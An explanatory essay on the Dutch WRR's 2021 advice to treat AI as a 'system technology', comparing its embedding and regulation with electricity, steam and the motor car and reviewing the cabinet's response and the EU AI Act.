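# Corien Prins and the WRR on AI as a "system technology"

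## What the WRR means by a system technology

The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR, from its Dutch initials) is an independent body that advises the Dutch government and parliament on long-term questions. In November 2021 it advised the government to treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a "system technology", a class in which it also put the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer. A system technology, in the council's sense, consists of many connected parts and changes many systems in society. Societies have absorbed such technologies before, usually over decades, and the council concluded that a government can learn from those cases what it will need to do about AI.

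### The council, its chair and the report

The WRR began provisionally in 1972 and became permanent under an act of 1976. Its members hold university chairs in fields from economics to water management. The council sets its own work programme, and outside reviewers read its studies before publication.

Corien Prins has chaired the WRR since April 2017. When she was appointed, she was dean of Tilburg Law School and professor of law and information technology at Tilburg University, and she had already sat on the council from 2008 to 2013, according to the WRR's *Appointment of new chairman of Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy* (2016). In an interview for Tilburg University's *Kick-off of the TAISIG Talks* (2022), she said that she taught one day a week and, as chair, took on all the council's projects on digitalisation. She recalled that her subject had once been fairly simple,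 covering software contracts, intellectual property and privacy, but now "it cuts across all areas of law". She had therefore seen one technology spread through a whole discipline before she made a similar claim about AI and society. She will step down in January 2027 after ten years, and Dirk Schoenmaker, a professor of finance in Rotterdam, will succeed her on 1 February, according to the Dutch central government's *Benoeming nieuwe voorzitter WRR* (2026).

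On 11 June 2018, the state secretary for economic affairs and climate submitted the cabinet's request for advice on AI. The minister, Stef Blok, gave that date in his *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2021), which sent the finished report to parliament and left the substantive reply to the next cabinet. Thirteen ministers and state secretaries from nine ministries backed the request, according to Oncologie.nu, a Dutch medical site that interviewed Prins in 2022. They wanted to know how AI might affect public values such as privacy and equality, and what it would take to give AI a good place in Dutch society. The project team interviewed more than 170 experts from municipalities, regulators, universities, companies and civil society.

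Prins, Sheikh and colleagues (2021) wrote *Opgave ai* on behalf of the full council, and Prins signed the letter submitting it to the prime minister on 5 November 2021. The team consisted of Prins, fellow council member Mark Bovens, project coordinators Haroon Sheikh and Erik Schrijvers, and staff members Eline de Jong and Monique Steijns. Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers published an English version, *Mission AI*, in January 2023. They adapted it for foreign readers but did not update it, so its account of what AI can do dates from 2021, a year before ChatGPT. On the first page, they expect people to keep writing advisory reports and most journalism.

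Prins told Oncologie.nu that the arrival of AI is best compared to that of electricity, the combustion engine or the computer, which spread everywhere, served all sorts of purposes and changed society deeply and unpredictably. She said AI now has to find its place in the same way, through a long interplay between society and technology whose outcome nobody can predict. In the team's many conversations, she had mostly heard two extremes, from people who thought AI would solve almost every problem in society and people who distrusted it, and she warned against both.

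### Three criteria from economics

The WRR's category of system technology is based on the "general-purpose technology", a concept the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced in 1992. It describes an invention with countless uses, unlike single-purpose inventions such as the lawnmower or the toaster. They set three criteria. The technology must be pervasive, meaning that it is used in many sectors, production processes and products. It must have great scope for technical improvement, so that its cost keeps falling and its efficiency keeps rising. And it must prompt "innovational complementarities", further inventions in the industries that use it, which together raise productivity across the economy.

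Most of the economic theory concerns the third criterion. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence’s New Clothes?*, describe the mechanism as a game between producers and users. When producers improve the technology, the industries that use it earn more from their own innovations. Those industries then spend more on the technology, which gives producers a reason to improve it again. The loop can also run backwards, since users who hold back give producers less reason to invest. The theory therefore allows several stable outcomes, some of them poor, so a technology with the right properties may still disappoint.

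Sheikh and colleagues apply the three criteria to AI in little more than a page. They judge AI to be well on the way to pervasiveness, citing its uses in manufacturing, farming, government, entertainment, finance and medicine. As evidence of improvement, they cite a run of research milestones and Moore's law, which they give as a doubling of computing power every two years. Their argument is weaker on the third criterion, complementary innovation. They see signs that AI raises productivity, but concede that it is "simply too young" for anyone to prove conclusively that complementary innovations exist. They rely instead on forecasts from Accenture, PwC, McKinsey and Deloitte, which predicted large productivity gains over the coming decade. These firms sell advice on adopting new technology, and a forecast of complementary innovation is not an example of it. Sheikh and colleagues nevertheless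 conclude that AI satisfies all three criteria.

Later research supports their case but does not settle it. In *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, a paper for the OECD, Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025) found that generative AI (which produces text, images or code) appears to meet all three criteria. They added that productivity gains may not be immediate, but were encouraged by how earlier general-purpose technologies developed. That reasoning is a little circular here, because the earlier cases are encouraging only if AI is also a general-purpose technology. In June 2026, Baily, Byrne and colleagues still called the effect on labour productivity uncertain in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*.

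### Why the WRR chose another term

That gap mattered less to the WRR than it would to an economist, because the council wanted to study qualitative change, such as the way railways altered the planning of cities. This was its first reason for dropping the economists' term "general-purpose technology". Research on general-purpose technologies examines whether an invention raises growth over a long period, and a model that could show such an effect has to account for a huge number of variables.

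The WRR also wanted to avoid the dispute over how to divide the history of technology into periods. Carlota Perez, a scholar of innovation, counts five technological clusters since the Industrial Revolution. Others count three or four industrial revolutions, or two "machine ages", and many give exact start and end dates for each technology. Sheikh and colleagues set no dates and instead look for general patterns in a small number of cases. They acknowledge that they use the historical sources pragmatically.

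The WRR uses the word "system" in two senses. First, a system technology is made up of many components. Electricity needs generators, cables and batteries, and AI needs data and hardware. Second, it acts on society's systems and processes, which have to adapt to it through trial and negotiation. The council preferred "system" to "general-purpose" because it wanted to draw attention to everything around the tool rather than to the tool's versatility.

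The second sense changed the answer to the cabinet's question. The ministries had asked about AI and public values, and many lists already existed. Sheikh and colleagues cite an inventory of more than 300 ethical codes and guidelines for AI. The WRR replied that nobody can complete such a list, because if AI can enter any setting, it can affect every value that matters there. It may even change the values, as the car did when long-distance travel and a new youth culture altered what people understood by freedom and privacy. Prins and colleagues also concluded that a group of experts or the officials of one or two ministries cannot steer a technology of this kind.

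Despite the new name, Sheikh and colleagues define a system technology by the same three characteristics as a general-purpose technology: pervasiveness, technical improvement and innovational complementarities. Any doubts about whether AI is a general-purpose technology therefore also apply to calling it a system technology.

### Likenesses and differences

Among system technologies, the council finds AI most similar to electricity. Both are partly intangible. People use electricity through toasters, lamps and radios, and AI through thermostats, watches and machines, whereas a steam engine is an object in its own right. Both are also "technology-radical", meaning that researchers' curiosity drove their development long before anyone knew what would make money. The combustion engine was "use-radical", because its developers had applications in mind from the start and commerce shaped it early.

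Sheikh and colleagues compare the state's role in AI with its role in aerospace, which governments developed directly, and in biotechnology, which grew mainly out of its economic promise. The American defence research agency DARPA was a key early funder of AI, but it paid for fundamental research, and military uses make up a small part of the total. They therefore place AI nearer to biotechnology. They add that innovation in AI is less centralised than in biotechnology, where most developers work in large laboratories, and that this affects researchers' ability to set common standards. Their 2021 judgement that AI is less centralised is in tension with Vannuccini and Prytkova's observation the same year that a few large companies drove most of AI's spread.

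The conditions in which system technologies emerge have changed more than the technologies themselves. Steam power developed in Britain when the government intervened little in the economy, and the car developed in a period of Keynesian policy. AI arrived when many people resisted strong state guidance. Citizens, journalists and campaigners have far more influence than factory workers had in the Industrial Revolution, and Trajtenberg describes a "democratisation of expectations": people are less willing to accept the burdens of technical change and expect a larger share of the gains. Markets are also more global, and trade agreements, human rights law and international standards bodies already limit what a single country can do.

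Sheikh and colleagues also distinguish AI from earlier system technologies by using the philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea of a "third-order" technology, which makes a second technology act on a third without a person in between. In an ordinary car the driver presses the brake pedal, whereas in a self-driving car the control system operates the brakes. Similarly, in many countries a camera that photographs a speeding car triggers a penalty notice to its registered keeper. Sheikh and colleagues think such technology raises new questions about human control, responsibility and legal liability, which the history of the steam engine probably does little to answer.

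### Disputes over the category

Scholars do not agree on which technologies belong in the class. Sheikh and colleagues report that one author found 28 in the literature, while others accept only a handful, and some include technologies as old as taming livestock and forging bronze. The printing press may not qualify, even though it changed the world, because it had few uses. The WRR uses the cases that scholars cite most often, which is sensible but means that it selects only proven successes. Vannuccini and Prytkova note that researchers have also included carbon nanotubes and 3D printing in the class. A comparison with four successes cannot show how often promising candidates fall short, although Sheikh and colleagues draw some parallels with nanotechnology and genetically modified organisms.

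In *Understanding successive industrial revolutions* (2019), the economic historian Alessandro Nuvolari argues that the usual approach relies on too rigid a chronology and ties technical change too closely to economic results. He prefers to compare "development blocks", groups of related innovations that together bring about a revolution. Sheikh and colleagues cite him with approval and answer part of his criticism by refusing to set dates, but the rest still applies to them. If such blocks bring about revolutions, AI may belong in the same block as the computer, whereas the WRR lists the two as separate technologies.

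Vannuccini and Prytkova doubt that AI fits the economists' concept of a general-purpose technology. In their data, AI had many uses but was not widely used. In 2019 AI jobs made up 2.4 per cent of American job advertisements in the information sector, the highest share of any sector, and 0.1 per cent in construction. In a survey of American firms for 2017, 2.8 per cent were using or testing machine learning. AI also had close substitutes, because most of its users could have gone back to older software or human staff. It improved in bursts, when advances in algorithms, chips and data came together, which made it look more like an infrastructure than a single invention. They consider it premature and possibly wrong to equate AI with a general-purpose technology, and propose the term "large technical system", which they illustrate with the internet.

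Their percentages predate generative AI and don't show how widely firms use AI in 2026, but the point about structure does not depend on them. Leusin, Jindra and Hain (2021), in *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, add that AI's pervasiveness is hard to measure because AI can become a module in almost any other technology. They also find the economists' framework inadequate, but they cite Vannuccini and Prytkova for this, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

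This criticism partly supports the WRR. In the 2024 journal version of *Artificial Intelligence’s new clothes?*, Vannuccini and Prytkova also call AI a "system technology", made up of algorithms, computing hardware and data. That is the council's first sense of the word, though they reach it without the three criteria. They use it to study the young AI industry and its imbalances of power, while the council focuses on society. Their 2021 paper attributes delays mostly to bottlenecks among AI's producers, who lack data, hardware and skills, whereas the WRR expects the delay to come from society's own adjustment.

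### From history to five tasks

Sheikh and colleagues say twice that they do not assume history will repeat itself, and both times they reject the idea that technology determines its own course. They also warn against extrapolating directly from the past. Given these limits, the comparison can suggest what a government should prepare for, but it gives much weaker grounds for predicting how fast or how far AI will change things.

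What the council took from the earlier cases is a set of five tasks for government and society. Prins gave Oncologie.nu some examples from medicine: care workers need to know how to tell a patient that AI played a part in the choice of treatment, and AI will only work in hospitals if the data are uniform, accessible and good enough. In one line each, the tasks are:

- Demystification: replace inflated hopes and fears, among which the council counted the idea of AI that equals every human ability, with a realistic grasp of the technology.
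- Contextualisation: prepare the technical and social surroundings that AI needs in order to work.
- Engagement: involve the people and organisations that have to live with AI, as well as the specialists.
- Regulation: set rules for the technology and its data, for its use and for its effects on society.
- Positioning: decide where the Netherlands stands in relation to other countries and international organisations.

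## Steam, electricity and the computer: why embedding is expected to take decades

The WRR uses "embedding" for the long process in which a technology and a society adjust to each other, through which the technology comes to work and people come to trust and govern it. Sheikh and colleagues accept that technologies now spread around the world faster than in the past, but they still expect embedding to be slow. Making a technology work and winning people's trust depend on social processes, which they think are "not necessarily faster-moving now than they used to be". Those processes advance unevenly, so embedding often takes decades even when the devices arrive quickly.

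With this argument, the council also responded to the two extremes Prins had warned against. Sheikh and colleagues thought the optimists were right about AI's potential. They also thought the sceptics, who pointed out that the predicted arrival of autonomous vehicles kept slipping, were right about the problems of the next few years.

The argument depends mostly on the cautious premise that social processes are "not necessarily" faster now than in the past. They may still be faster, and Sheikh and colleagues do not measure how quickly societies adjusted then and now. Instead, they rely on historical cases, of which electricity has the best figures.

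### How American factories went electric

Inventors had working light bulbs by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, as History News Network recounts. The economic historian Paul David examined this delay in his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electric generator). At the turn of the century, only 3 per cent of American homes used electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machines, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer and ChatGPT*, an article about David's paper in the newsletter Faster, Please!

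Other historical data support David's account and show what followed. According to Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, American factories had 10.99 million horsepower in 1899, of which electric motors accounted for 494,000, or 4.5 per cent. The shares for 1904 and 1909 are calculated in the same way. This measure is rough because the total includes the engines that drove factories' own generators. Estimates for later years come from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003) and from Devine (1983), who dates the first electric motor in a factory to 1884.

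| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 4.5 per cent | Atack and Bateman |
| 1904 | 11.6 per cent | Atack and Bateman |
| 1909 | 25.4 per cent | Atack and Bateman |
| 1919 | just over 50 per cent | David and Wright |
| 1929 | about 78 per cent | Devine |

How long the electrification of factories took depends on when one starts counting. Electric motors supplied half of factory power 38 years after the first generating stations, but only 20 years after they had passed 4 per cent. Forecasts for AI based on this case can likewise be much shorter or longer, depending on whether one counts from the laboratory or from the first mass-market product.

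The buildings caused the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine drove the whole production line through belts that all ran at the same speed, and the factory was built on several floors around it. *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* describes three stages. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the long shafts. Next, they divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. Finally, they removed the shafts and gave every machine its own motor.

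Electric drive saved a little energy, but the larger gain came in the third stage, when owners could rearrange the factory. As David and Wright explain, a building without overhead shafts could be lighter and have a single storey. Machines could stand in the order the work passed through them, and a manager could alter one department without stopping the rest.

Factory owners waited mainly because it did not pay to replace plants that still worked, and many just added motors to their existing equipment. The power supply also held them back, because electricity rates fell substantially in real terms only after 1914 to 1917, once large regional utilities had largely escaped regulation by town governments and could raise capital for bigger networks. Consistent with this, Atack and Bateman's figures show that in 1909 factories still generated their own current for nearly two-thirds of motor horsepower.

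### The productivity paradox

For about three decades, American manufacturing output grew by less than 1 per cent a year relative to the capital and labour used to produce it. The rate then rose to more than 5 per cent between 1919 and 1929. Sheikh and colleagues use the term "productivity paradox" for such a delay, in which a technology spreads but productivity barely improves. Economists knew the problem from computers, which Robert Solow had said could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David argued that computers were at the stage electricity had reached in 1900. Firms first have to work out how to reorganise, which takes time and money, and the returns come later.

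When the gains came, productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, according to David and Wright. They compare this broad growth to yeast, which makes the whole dough rise. Growth in the 1970s and 1980s was more like mushrooms, which come up in scattered places for unrelated reasons.

David and Wright also warn against attributing the productivity surge of the 1920s to electricity alone. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly industrial wage was 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Employers hired more selectively, and workers changed jobs less often. Heavy investment in new plant made it easier to reorganise the work and the building together. The timing of the surge therefore depended partly on events unrelated to electric motors, so the forty-year delay is a poor basis for predicting the next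 one.

David also cautioned in the 1990 paper that computers are not dynamos, partly because a company's information and the procedures around it do not wear out as a factory does. An office can keep its old system indefinitely, while a factory owner eventually has to rebuild. In this respect, computers may be harder to adopt than electricity was.

### Steam, barcodes and online shopping

Sheikh and colleagues conclude from such cases that a system technology works only as part of a cluster, with "supporting technologies" in place from the start. In Britain the first steam engines ran only near coal mines, where their fuel was. The tractor needed its own network of suppliers, and early models were less reliable than horses. Farmers first found them useful on the open prairies of the Midwest, where there were too few animals to work the land, and people long assumed that horses and tractors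 would keep working side by side. *Electrical Systems in Retrospect and Prospect* reports that steam took a hundred years to overtake water power in America, where water led until 1870.

The WRR uses the term "emergent technologies" for technologies that develop independently and later give the system technology an unexpected push. Its example is household electricity. Candles and gas lamps were easier ways to light a house, so households were slow to adopt electricity until the electric iron and other appliances gave them more reasons to want it.

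The barcode and online shopping followed a similar course. Shops had the first barcode scanners in the mid-1970s, but organizations along the production chain took another 30 years to adapt their equipment and procedures. Amazon began in 1994, amid great expectations, and online shopping needed more than two decades to take off. It depended on secure, convenient payment and on regional distribution centres. Sheikh and colleagues note that such preparations can go unseen while a technology appears to be failing, and that its use may then grow suddenly.

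The surroundings can also change to suit the machine, which the council calls "enveloping", a term it takes from Floridi. Cars perform badly in open country, so engineers improved motoring by building paved roads as well as better cars. The single-storey electric factory is another example, as would be the uniform hospital data that Prins wanted for medical AI. Enveloping can require people to adapt to the technology, an idea that Sheikh and colleagues admit tends to meet resistance.

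The waiting times in these cases get shorter, from a century for American steam to about four decades for factory electricity, three for the barcode and a little over two for online shopping. The comparison is loose, because each figure measures something different, and the barcode and online shopping are uses of the computer rather than separate system technologies. Still, the council's own examples offer some support for expecting AI to move faster than electricity did.

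### Three clocks

The best-known recent argument that embedding AI will take decades is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy and society, but "on the timescale of decades". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word "normal" isn't meant to belittle AI. They separate the invention of new methods, the development of products from those methods, and people's adoption of the products, and argue that each has its own speed limit. They write that "the speed of human, organizational, and institutional change" limits diffusion (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that advances in capability follow a different logic from adoption, which depends on how fast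 people change their behaviour and organisations find new business models.

People debating AI often conflate how fast its abilities grow, how fast people take it up and how fast institutions adapt. Knowing one of these speeds tells us little about the others. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 published a forecast of AI up to 2026. They call his technical predictions eerily accurate, while those about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. He is only one forecaster, but his unusual accuracy about the technology did not carry over to its social effects.

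Generative AI reached about 44 per cent of workers in a third of the time personal computers took to reach a similar level, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. By August 2026, the tracker found, 60.8 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, and 40.5 per cent of workers used it for their jobs. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* reports, from polling by Epoch AI and Ipsos, that the share of American adults who used AI at least six days a week rose from 8 per cent in March 2026 to 19 per cent in August.

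Surveys of AI adoption produce different figures partly because they count different things. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) takes three American figures for late 2025 from a Federal Reserve note. About 18 per cent of firms used AI when every firm counted equally, whatever its size. About 41 per cent of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. The third survey arrived at 78 per cent because it weighted firms by their number of employees, so an executive who answered yes counted for the firm's whole workforce. The figure for workers barely changed between then and August 2026, even though near-daily use grew.

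This fast take-up is compatible with the WRR's argument, whose first premise is that technologies now spread faster. Take-up was also fast because, in the council's terms, earlier decades of embedding had put the supporting technologies in place. Offices had to buy and install personal computers, whereas people could use generative AI on machines and networks they already had.

Workers still use generative AI for little of their working time. According to the Harvard University tracker, they spent 5.3 per cent of all working hours using it and saved 2.1 per cent of hours by doing so. If users work average hours, they spend about 13 per cent of their working time with it and save about 5 per cent. Even if every saved hour went into equally productive work, output per hour across the workforce would rise by only about 2 per cent. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues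 (2026) call adoption "widespread but shallow". Generative AI is used in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of the workers use it, and even among people who do very similar work, some use it and others do not.

Defenders of the decades argument could dismiss any adoption figure by replying that take-up is not embedding. The experience of American factories in the 1920s suggests that better evidence against them would be a sharp rise in productivity growth across nearly all industries within a few years. The tracker's time savings, about 2 per cent of hours in all, are small beside the factories' gain of more than 5 per cent a year, and Baily and colleagues still called the effect on labour productivity uncertain in June 2026. This is only weak support for the WRR, because small gains would be expected four years after ChatGPT whether the full effect takes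 ten years or forty.

### When AI does the adapting

AI can do some of the work of adaptation itself, whereas a dynamo could not redesign the factory around it. For example, AI can rewrite an old program in a newer programming language. This is a reason to doubt the premise that social adjustment is no faster than before.

This ability could weaken the main cause of delay in David and Wright's account. Factory owners kept their shafts because scrapping a working plant did not pay, and many banks and ministries keep their old software for the same reason. If AI makes replacement cheap, much of that reason disappears, along with some of the inertia that David expected from information systems because they never wear out.

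Rewriting a program is an easy kind of adaptation, though, because the old program shows what the new one has to do, a single owner can approve the change, and users can keep their habits. It is more like replacing a steam engine with an electric motor than rearranging the factory floor.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the November sequel to the 2025 essay, accept that AI may well speed up drug discovery. But clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. AI can draft the trial plan and analyse the results, but it can't shorten the wait for a side effect that takes two years to appear. Sheikh and colleagues say that doctors, judges and accountants will be reluctant to use a tool that does not meet their profession's standards.

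Kapoor and colleagues don't treat these obstacles as fixed. They ask whether simulation could replace some drug testing and whether regulators could work differently. They attribute an opposing view, that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would remove such bottlenecks, to many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued against this view in 2025, saying that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design.

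That reply is convincing about trials and laws, but less so about competition. American manufacturers got the full benefit of electric motors when they built new plants, and a new company designed around AI would similarly not have to persuade an existing organisation to change. Old institutions might then lose their work to newcomers before they finished adapting, at least in trades that need no licence or public mandate.

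The council's second premise therefore looks weakest where adaptation means producing something, such as code or a design, and strongest where people must gain experience, reach agreement or accept liability. Even there, societies partly choose the pace. A legislature can require a human signature on every benefit decision or quickly drop the requirement, and we cannot predict which it will do from the history of the electric motor. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits on AI are, "and should be", external to it, so they are judging what societies ought to want as well as making a forecast.

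## The motor car: how rules followed a technology into society

In the early twentieth century, many people expected the motor car to clean up the city, where large amounts of horse dung stank and spread disease. In *AI as a System Technology*, the historical chapter of *Mission AI*, Sheikh and colleagues point out that these hopes were partly right, because streets did become cleaner and more pleasant without horses. But people had not realised that cars would bring pollution of their own and make cities less pleasant in other ways.

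The WRR uses the car mainly to show how a society makes rules for a machine whose effects it cannot foresee. Early owners drove for sport and for their health, believing that the thin air at high speed was good for the lungs. Others saw the car as a carriage without a horse. Shoshana Zuboff, who studies technology and business, uses the term "horseless carriage syndrome" for this habit of treating something new as a better version of something old. Sheikh and colleagues suspect that we may be doing the same when we talk about "autonomous vehicles".

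The car affected some values that few people would have connected with transport. The legal historian Sarah Seo has shown that the car, a symbol of freedom, also gave the police far more power over citizens' private lives. A committee asked in 1905 to list the values at stake would surely have included safety, but probably not protection from police searches. Because of such surprises, the council gave the cabinet no list of values for AI, though it considers lists useful for problems that are already visible.

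The argument does not extend to the car's gravest harm, though. Smog and police powers were hard to foresee, but fatal collisions were no surprise, since the first ones set off protests.

### Roads, streets and Detroit

Governments began building roads for the car early on. Many people doubted that the car would ever be practical, because a horse was easy to manoeuvre and needed no special surface. The US Congress passed road acts in 1916 and 1921 that Sheikh and colleagues consider crucial to the car's success. Private firms supplied other parts of the system, such as Ford's dealer network and the outlets for tyres, batteries and spare parts.

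The next dispute was over who could use the street. Cars gradually pushed market traders, riders and pedestrians off the roadway, and many people resented cars as toys of the wealthy. Motorists complained that horses caused congestion, while riders complained about the space used for parking. During the 1930s the car lobby persuaded the public that roads were mainly for motor vehicles. Children learned to look out for cars when crossing the road, and crossing a junction diagonally became an offence. Campaigners also called for fast roads reserved for motorists, which eventually led to motorways.

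The dispute ended differently across countries. In the United States the car became the dominant means of transport, whereas European countries developed public transport and accommodated pedestrians more, which helped poorer people to get around. In 1970 an activist engineer in the Netherlands invented the speed hump, and a few years later the Dutch government approved the *woonerf*, a residential zone where pedestrians have priority. Countries with much the same cars therefore ended up with quite different streets, which supports the council's view that technology does not determine its own course.

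Market power became concentrated in Detroit, home of General Motors, Ford and Chrysler. In the 1920s the United States and Canada made nearly 90 per cent of the world's cars, trucks and tractors. Sheikh and colleagues find the same pattern in railways, electricity and oil. The public first admires the leading companies as innovators, then grows wary as their power increases, and the companies argue that the market can regulate itself. Defenders of the car industry argued that users, not manufacturers, were responsible for safety.

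### Thirty-five years of Dutch traffic rules

The Netherlands introduced its first urban speed limit in 1957. Motorway limits followed in 1974, in response to the dangers of growing traffic. From 1975 everyone in the front of a car had to wear a seatbelt, but people in the back did not have to until 1992. Regular roadworthiness tests for all vehicles began in 1982.

The WRR concludes from this sequence that no single law was enough, because each rule dealt with one danger and traffic kept producing others. It also concludes that the government's role grew as the car's effects became clearer and people came to depend on it. Lawmakers usually begin with flexible instruments, such as guidelines and experimental laws, and move towards binding rules as they learn more. General and specific rules can also work side by side. For example, the Dutch Road Traffic Act applies to everyone on the road,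 but only motorists must carry third-party insurance.

The council also concludes that regulation can help a technology succeed, and it calls the supposed conflict between the two a myth. Sheikh and colleagues argue that without safety tests, seatbelts, insurance and traffic rules, driving would be much more dangerous and "probably be less popular". The Dutch dates only partly fit this claim. If the motorway limit was a response to growing traffic, then traffic had grown without it. These rules may have kept the car acceptable once it was common, but they came too late to explain its spread.

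Their example of factory-made food is more convincing. Nineteenth-century producers whitened milk with chalk and gypsum and sometimes diluted it with dirty water, which spread typhoid and tuberculosis. Buyers could not see this, so inspection and certification gave them a reason to trust the product. A patient whose doctor relies on AI is in much the same position.

Britain's Red Flag Acts are the council's example of a harmful rule. In the second half of the nineteenth century, these laws required a person with a red flag to walk in front of any mechanical vehicle on a public road, which held the vehicle to walking pace and removed much of its value. But Parliament passed the best-known of the acts in 1865 with heavy steam vehicles in mind, some twenty years before the first petrol car. The trouble was partly that the rule stayed in place when a different machine arrived. Early regulation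 therefore needs a review date, and the Red Flag Acts are poor evidence that lawmakers should have waited to regulate.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why regulation is hard to time: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, companies, habits and buildings have formed around the technology, so change is slow and expensive, and lawmakers lack the power to impose it.

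Around 1900, electric cars competed with several kinds of combustion engine. Petrol won, partly because electric cars had a short range, and people largely stopped discussing the alternatives. Early choices also persist in road building. Planners often lay a new road along an old route, even a poor one, because moving the houses and businesses beside it would cost too much. Sheikh and colleagues see the same problem in the internet, whose designers valued openness and left security gaps that nobody can now close without rebuilding large parts of the network.

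Sheikh and colleagues argue that between a technology's introduction and its entrenchment there are tipping points, when problems have become visible and a government can still act. The opportunity may last for years or pass quickly, and it shrinks when development is fast or adoption is wide. Sheikh and colleagues find it too simple to treat the dilemma as a reason to leave new technologies alone, as some readers do, and they cite the ethicist Wendell Wallach, who calls the dilemma a dogma.

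Tipping points are much easier to recognise afterwards, so a minister needs a way to notice them at the time. The council proposes collecting early signals from courts, inspectorates, members of parliament and civil society, and keeping registers of errors. Where a risk is already known, lawmakers can clarify or amend existing rules fairly soon. Courts can also help clarify existing rules. In 1921 the Dutch supreme court had to decide whether taking electricity counted as theft, since the law on theft referred to removing goods and electricity is not a tangible object.

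### What the council advised

The council made two recommendations for each of its five tasks and a final one on organisation. Its main advice on regulation was to draw up a broad legislative agenda that would treat AI as part of designing a "digital living environment". The council compared this to land-use planning. Cars and electricity forced legislators to decide where roads and cables should go and what landscape to give up for them, and these decisions involved more than one ministry.

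In 1998 the Dutch Ministry of Justice set a precedent with a 234-page paper on legislation for the "information superhighway", which contained both principles for lawmakers and specific proposals. Sheikh and colleagues compare it favourably with the government's later digitalisation strategy, which they describe as largely a list of practical action points. They want the new agenda to address growing surveillance, the public sector's dependence on technology companies, and the concentration of power in a few of those companies, a problem that also arose with Detroit's carmakers.

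The council also recommended algorithm registers, public lists in which government bodies describe the algorithms they use. Amsterdam already had one, which covered parking enforcement, reports of public nuisance and action against illegal subletting. It described each algorithm's training data, how officials used the output and how they dealt with bias. In January 2021 the Dutch parliament called for a national register after an inquiry into the childcare allowances scandal, in which the tax authorities had misused citizens' data. The council warned that a register has real value only if it starts a conversation with the people the algorithms affect.

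Prins and colleagues proposed an AI coordination centre, where policy departments, regulators and executive agencies would meet regularly and learn from one another. A ministerial subcommittee would give the centre political backing, so that ministers could make policy quickly when necessary. The group thought it was too early for a separate ministry or a dedicated AI regulator.

### What the cabinet accepted

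In its autumn 2022 response, *Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport ‘Opgave AI’*, the Dutch cabinet agreed with much of the council's analysis but on several points offered less than the council had asked for.

| The council's advice | The cabinet's reply |
|---|---|
| Algorithm registers | Accepted, with a plan to make registration a legal duty for government bodies, at least for high-risk algorithms |
| A broad legislative agenda | Agreed that government should steer, but saw no use in broad advance choices about how to regulate |
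| A Dutch "AI identity", meaning a choice of fields in which to develop and use AI | Declined to choose fields, and preferred knowledge that several sectors can use |
| Training and certification for people who work with AI | Promised no new system, and pointed to future EU standards and existing courses |
| An AI coordination centre | Offered regular talks on AI between all ministries |
| A ministerial subcommittee | Relied on a new committee of senior officials, which advises the existing subcommittees |

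On legislation, the Dutch cabinet argued that the right instrument depends on the context, that the existing legal framework was broadly fit for algorithms, and that the EU was the most effective level for changing the digital market. The council would agree with the first point, since it also wanted governments to choose instruments case by case. But the council's agenda was mainly about which social questions the law should take up, and the cabinet's objection to broad choices about method does not address which questions those should be.

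The cabinet's reply on organisation falls more clearly short of what Prins had asked for. In her covering letter, she had called it essential that the new structure have political as well as official backing. The cabinet had a member responsible for coordinating digital affairs, but its new committee consisted of officials, mostly at director-general level.

The national algorithm register went online in December 2022. Since January 2023 the Dutch Data Protection Authority has coordinated the supervision of algorithms, a role the governing parties had announced in their coalition agreement. On this point the government acted sooner than the council, which had considered a dedicated regulator premature.

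### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, a few months before the WRR finished its report. As Sheikh and colleagues describe it, the proposal sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, low and minimal. The unacceptable uses included systems that exploit vulnerable people, harmful manipulation and social scoring by public bodies. The proposal also banned biometric identification in principle, with narrow exceptions such as searches for missing children. Providers of high-risk systems would need a quality system, technical documentation, logs and human supervision.

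The council welcomed this approach because it is based on what people use AI for. Applying the same rules to self-driving cars and to refrigerators that order food would make little sense. Sheikh and colleagues also thought sorting by risk would help authorities spot problems early, as the first traffic accidents had done for the car.

They nevertheless found several weaknesses in the proposal. It left much of the detail to European standards bodies, which are open to commercial lobbying and have little experience with fundamental rights. It gave citizens no right to complain or to challenge a decision. Because its legal basis was the single market, it set minimum requirements for products but did not set out what society should want from AI. In the car analogy, the proposal was closest to a roadworthiness test plus some traffic rules, while the council also wanted a debate about what the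 street is for.

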